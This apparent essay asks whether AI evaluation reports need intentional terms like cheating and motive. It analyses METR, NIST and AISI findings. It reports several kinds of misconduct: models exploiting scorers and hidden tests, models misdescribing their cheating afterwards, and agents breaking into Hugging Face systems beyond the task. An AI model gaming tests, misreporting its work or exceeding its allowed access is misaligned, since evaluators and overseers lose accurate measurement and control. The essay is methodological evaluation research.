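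If one model did this in every harness and other models rarely did, evaluators could attribute the tendency to that model. If every model did it in one harness, they should look for the cause in that harness's prompts or checks. If it appeared only with a particular pair of model and harness, and disappeared when either was changed, the tendency would belong to the pair, and searching inside the model for a goal might not explain it.

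## Where evaluators speak of cheating, intent and motive

Evaluators call it cheating when an agent weakens a test to get a clean report, and in ordinary English cheating is deliberate. They also write about an agent's intentions and motives. If an agent can be defined without referring to intention, it should be possible to replace these words too, or at least to say what meaning is lost without them.

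### Three estimates for one model

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon isn't how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

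METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
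|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

The estimates can differ so much because each treats cheating differently. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four within the rules, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards the four tasks where it cheated, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Its estimated horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first count and longer under the other two.

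METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The lowest is based on the assumption that every run with cheating would otherwise have failed, although the agent might have solved some of those tasks properly. Discarding those runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the resulting interval extends beyond five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

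All three rows use the same model and logs. They differ only in the success condition, which METR chose. Each row can be calculated without knowing what Sol was trying to do, but somebody first had to decide which runs to put in the disputed group.

### What makes a run count as cheating

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. "Disallows" refers to the task's rules. "Bugs" and "expected" refer to what the task's designers intended, since exposing the tests is a bug only if someone meant to hide them. The definition does not mention the model's reasoning.

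NIST, the US standards agency, holds that a measurement's validity depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model's intent was. In one of its examples, agents repairing bugs in real software projects searched the projects' histories and found information about later versions of the code. A human developer might well read that history too, but if an agent copies a later repair from it, the score no longer measures skill at repairing bugs. NIST therefore doesn't limit cheating to explicit rule-breaking, and it doesn't ask whether the model should have known better.

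*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating more narrowly. An action counts only if it is outside the task's scope or the rules explicitly forbid it. AISI applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent", but it also defines cheating as action taken "in order to achieve a goal" through a shortcut, which, read strictly, is a claim about the agent's purpose.

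Evaluators can't simply drop the phrase "attempted to cheat", because they count attempts as well as successes, and an attempt usually implies an aim. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a programming task on which agents often assumed that the answers were stored nearby and wrote code to read them, though no answers were there. METR counted these runs as cheating, with some doubt about whether the word fitted. The agents were like Scheffler's prospector, who looks for gold in a hill that has none. But an evaluator can read the code and work out what it was written to retrieve. "Attempted to cheat" can then mean that the action would have given the agent a forbidden advantage if the answers had been stored where the code looked for them. Under this definition, evaluators can count attempts without attributing a purpose to the agent.

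In 2025, METR used a language model to search for suspicious runs and asked it how likely it was that the agent was "intentionally cheating (as opposed to accidentally)". Because this monitor raised many false alarms, METR used its answers only to select runs for people to review. People couldn't always tell whether a violation was intentional either. One task allowed only a small set of operations from a software library, and models often used forbidden ones. METR couldn't determine whether this was a learned strategy or whether the models had forgotten the instruction, so it left the task out of its figures.

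Whether an agent breaks a rule because it forgot it or for strategic reasons makes no difference to the calculation of its time horizon. For that calculation, an evaluator can replace "the agent cheated" with "the agent used means that the task's rules or design exclude". But a user who wants to know whether a reminder would help needs to know why the agent broke the rule, because a reminder should work on a forgetful agent and may not work on a strategic one.

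Evaluators can test that difference without settling what the agent intended. On another task, METR added instructions to the prompt and ran OpenAI's o3 model 20 times with each version. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect. In most runs o3 still described a plan to exploit the scorer, which forgetting does not explain well.

METR also asked o3 whether one of its plans adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" all ten times, though on some other tasks it reliably answered that its exploits were acceptable. The ten answers are good evidence that the model could classify the plan correctly when asked, but weaker evidence that this classification played any part in producing the plan.

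Later results give more reason for caution about self-reports. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it in some runs, but when asked afterwards, models described these attempts as wrong less than half the time. They also often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes for each action, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. A definition that required a stated intention to cheat would have missed many of these runs.

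### Failing the test and helping the user

An agent can also fail a test by doing something useful. In the benchmark τ2-bench, one model plays a customer and the agent has to serve that customer under a company's rules. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" one of its flight-booking problems as written, but found a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better solution.

Some failures of this kind are easier to judge. An audit of Terminal-Bench found that a task might ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place. An agent could write a good script and still fail because it saved the script somewhere else. A grader can therefore fail work that serves the task's purpose, as well as pass work that doesn't.

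| | Serves the task's purpose | Doesn't serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the grader | A correct repair to auth.ts | o3 changes what "equal" means in the scorer's software, so every comparison succeeds |
| Fails the grader | A working script in an unexpected folder | A repair that leaves the login broken |

The flight booking is harder to classify because the people involved may have different purposes. Suppose an airline forbids changes to its cheapest tickets but allows upgrades, and allows changes to upgraded tickets. An agent that upgrades a ticket and then changes it has followed every rule. The passenger is pleased, but the airline may have meant to prevent passengers with the cheapest tickets from changing their flights this way.

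The agent in this example wouldn't be cheating by AISI's definition, since it stays within the rules. NIST's concern with the evaluator's intent would still apply, because the test's author didn't foresee the agent's solution. That solution would make the score too low instead of too high, but the test would still measure the wrong thing.

Opus 4.5's loophole and Sol's exploits both used a gap that somebody had left open. Anthropic calls the loophole creative and METR calls the exploits cheating. Both labels are reasonable, because the loophole helped the user while the exploits only helped the score. To explain that difference, an evaluator has to mention what users and test authors want, but doesn't have to mention what the agent wants. The booking alone wouldn't reveal what the agent wants, because a system organised around the passenger's interests might have found the loophole, and so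 might one organised around completing whatever request it received.

Anthropic advises evaluators to write tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to make everything the grader checks clear from the task description. This would prevent the failure over the missing folder, but it helps less with loopholes, because a task writer can't specify a verdict on a solution nobody has thought of.

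### Stated intentions without actions

Zhang and colleagues, the Shanghai group that crossed models with harnesses, use "intent" for something a script can detect. In an audit of Kimi K2.7's attempts at office work, they looked for what they call action-realization gaps. A gap occurs when the reasoning in a response states an action the model is about to take, but the response contains neither a tool request nor visible text. For example, the reasoning might end with "Next I'll open the March budget", and the response stops there. A harness that ends its loop whenever a response has no tool request would record this as an ordinary finish.

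Kimi made 400 attempts with each harness. The audit found gaps in 162 attempts with Pi CLI (40.5%) and 27 with Codex CLI (6.75%), but none with OpenCode or DeepAgents. In all but one case, the records contain no later response linked to the gap, so the announced step seems to have been dropped.

The gaps explain little of Kimi's low scores with Pi CLI and Codex CLI. With either harness, attempts with a gap scored less than 1.3 points below attempts without one. However, the averages were so low that a gap could not have reduced scores by much.

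The same model announced tasks without doing them in two-fifths of its attempts with one harness and in none with another. Weak will or insincerity, which people would suspect in a colleague who kept doing this, is therefore not a good explanation. The cause more likely lies in how the model and the harness exchange requests, although the audit doesn't identify it. A better recovery procedure can't fully explain the difference, since OpenCode had no such failures even though it has no external fallback for them.

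We can therefore replace "stated intent" with "a sentence in the reasoning that describes a coming action" without changing any number in the audit, because the script searched only for such sentences. The replacement drops only the suggestion that the model was committed to the step. If the model had been committed in Bratman's sense, we would expect it to return to the March budget at the next opportunity, but the audit doesn't measure whether it did.

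### The motive for an attack

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents taking a computer-security test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked, more than a wish to steal the answers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which published the report, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

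The claim about motive needs a different kind of evidence. An evaluator can establish rule-breaking by comparing a log with the rules, and stated intent by finding a sentence that states it. A motive is supposed to explain why the agents acted, so the claim could be false even if the investigators described every message and command correctly.

Most of the evidence is the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. For 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, the model tagged each agent's apparent reasons, of which there could be several.

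| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack in the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents had both of the top two tags, so we can't tell from these counts which reason mattered more. The word "primarily" is based on a second classification, which gave each agent one main motive. This was the scorer for around 60% of agents and solutions or records of other runs for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues warn that these two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent could want those records for something other than finding a solution.

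They also say they had no time to check the tags in detail, and that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. A summary written that way may report an agent's justification as its motive. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The 100 agents all joined at the peak, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started the attack.

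Some of the behaviour supports the claim independently. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, so searching for a legitimate solution would have made little sense. One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs used in the test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. This is a little like the causal test of agency, in which the experimenter removes a consequence and checks whether the behaviour stops, but it is one case without a control.

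Another possible explanation is that the agents were mainly joining in with one another. Over 90% of the agents active on a shared message board at the time quickly joined the attack, and agents often took up whatever work was under way without much deliberation. According to an OpenAI researcher, training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations. An agent that was mainly joining in might still have written about the scorer, because the messages it had just read were about the scorer.

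A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that AISI has criticised much research on scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unwanted aims, for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Researchers could run similar agents in a sealed simulation and vary whether an attack appears to offer the scorer's code, the answers, both or neither. If far fewer agents joined the attack when the scorer's code was missing, but about as many joined when the answers were missing, the motive claim would have strong support. If they joined even when there was nothing to find, the rival explanation would look more plausible.

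### Rewriting a motive

The experiment suggests a way to restate the claim without the word "motivated": most of the agents wouldn't have joined if the information available to them had indicated that the attack couldn't reveal anything about the scorer. This is still an explanation and could turn out to be false, but accepting it doesn't require saying that the agents wanted anything.

The restatement has to refer to the information available to the agents because the facts alone wouldn't explain what they did. Many had concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, which Wijk and colleagues say was wrong. Much of the agents' work was therefore a response to a check that didn't exist, and it would look pointless in an account that mentioned only the real consequences of their actions.

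In ordinary language, the agents had a false belief. An investigator could instead list the sentences about the check in each agent's context and the outputs that followed. This might be manageable for one agent. For hundreds, the investigator would need to recognise that many differently worded sentences described the same check, and that different projects, such as altering a transcript or tampering with the scorer, were ways of getting past it. Grouping them like this is already close to taking the intentional stance. Without this grouping, the description would be much longer and would do little to help predict what the next agent will do.

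The goals that people set from outside don't fill this gap either. The agents had instructions to use one specified vulnerability, and they plainly weren't following them. A better guess is that they were trying to pass their own tests, but some agents risked failing in order to gather information for the others. One agent reasoned that an experiment would help its peers even though the agent itself wouldn't be there to see the result, and called this altruistic. A goal such as "help the group defeat the scorer" predicts these cases better than the task instructions or the agent's own score.

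Even so, that goal may not have been an intention in Bratman's sense. Other agents had often asked for these experiments, and sometimes pressed hard for them, so some of the volunteers may have been responding to the latest request in their context. To find out whether they were committed to the group's project, an investigator would have to see what they did when no other agent was asking for experiments.
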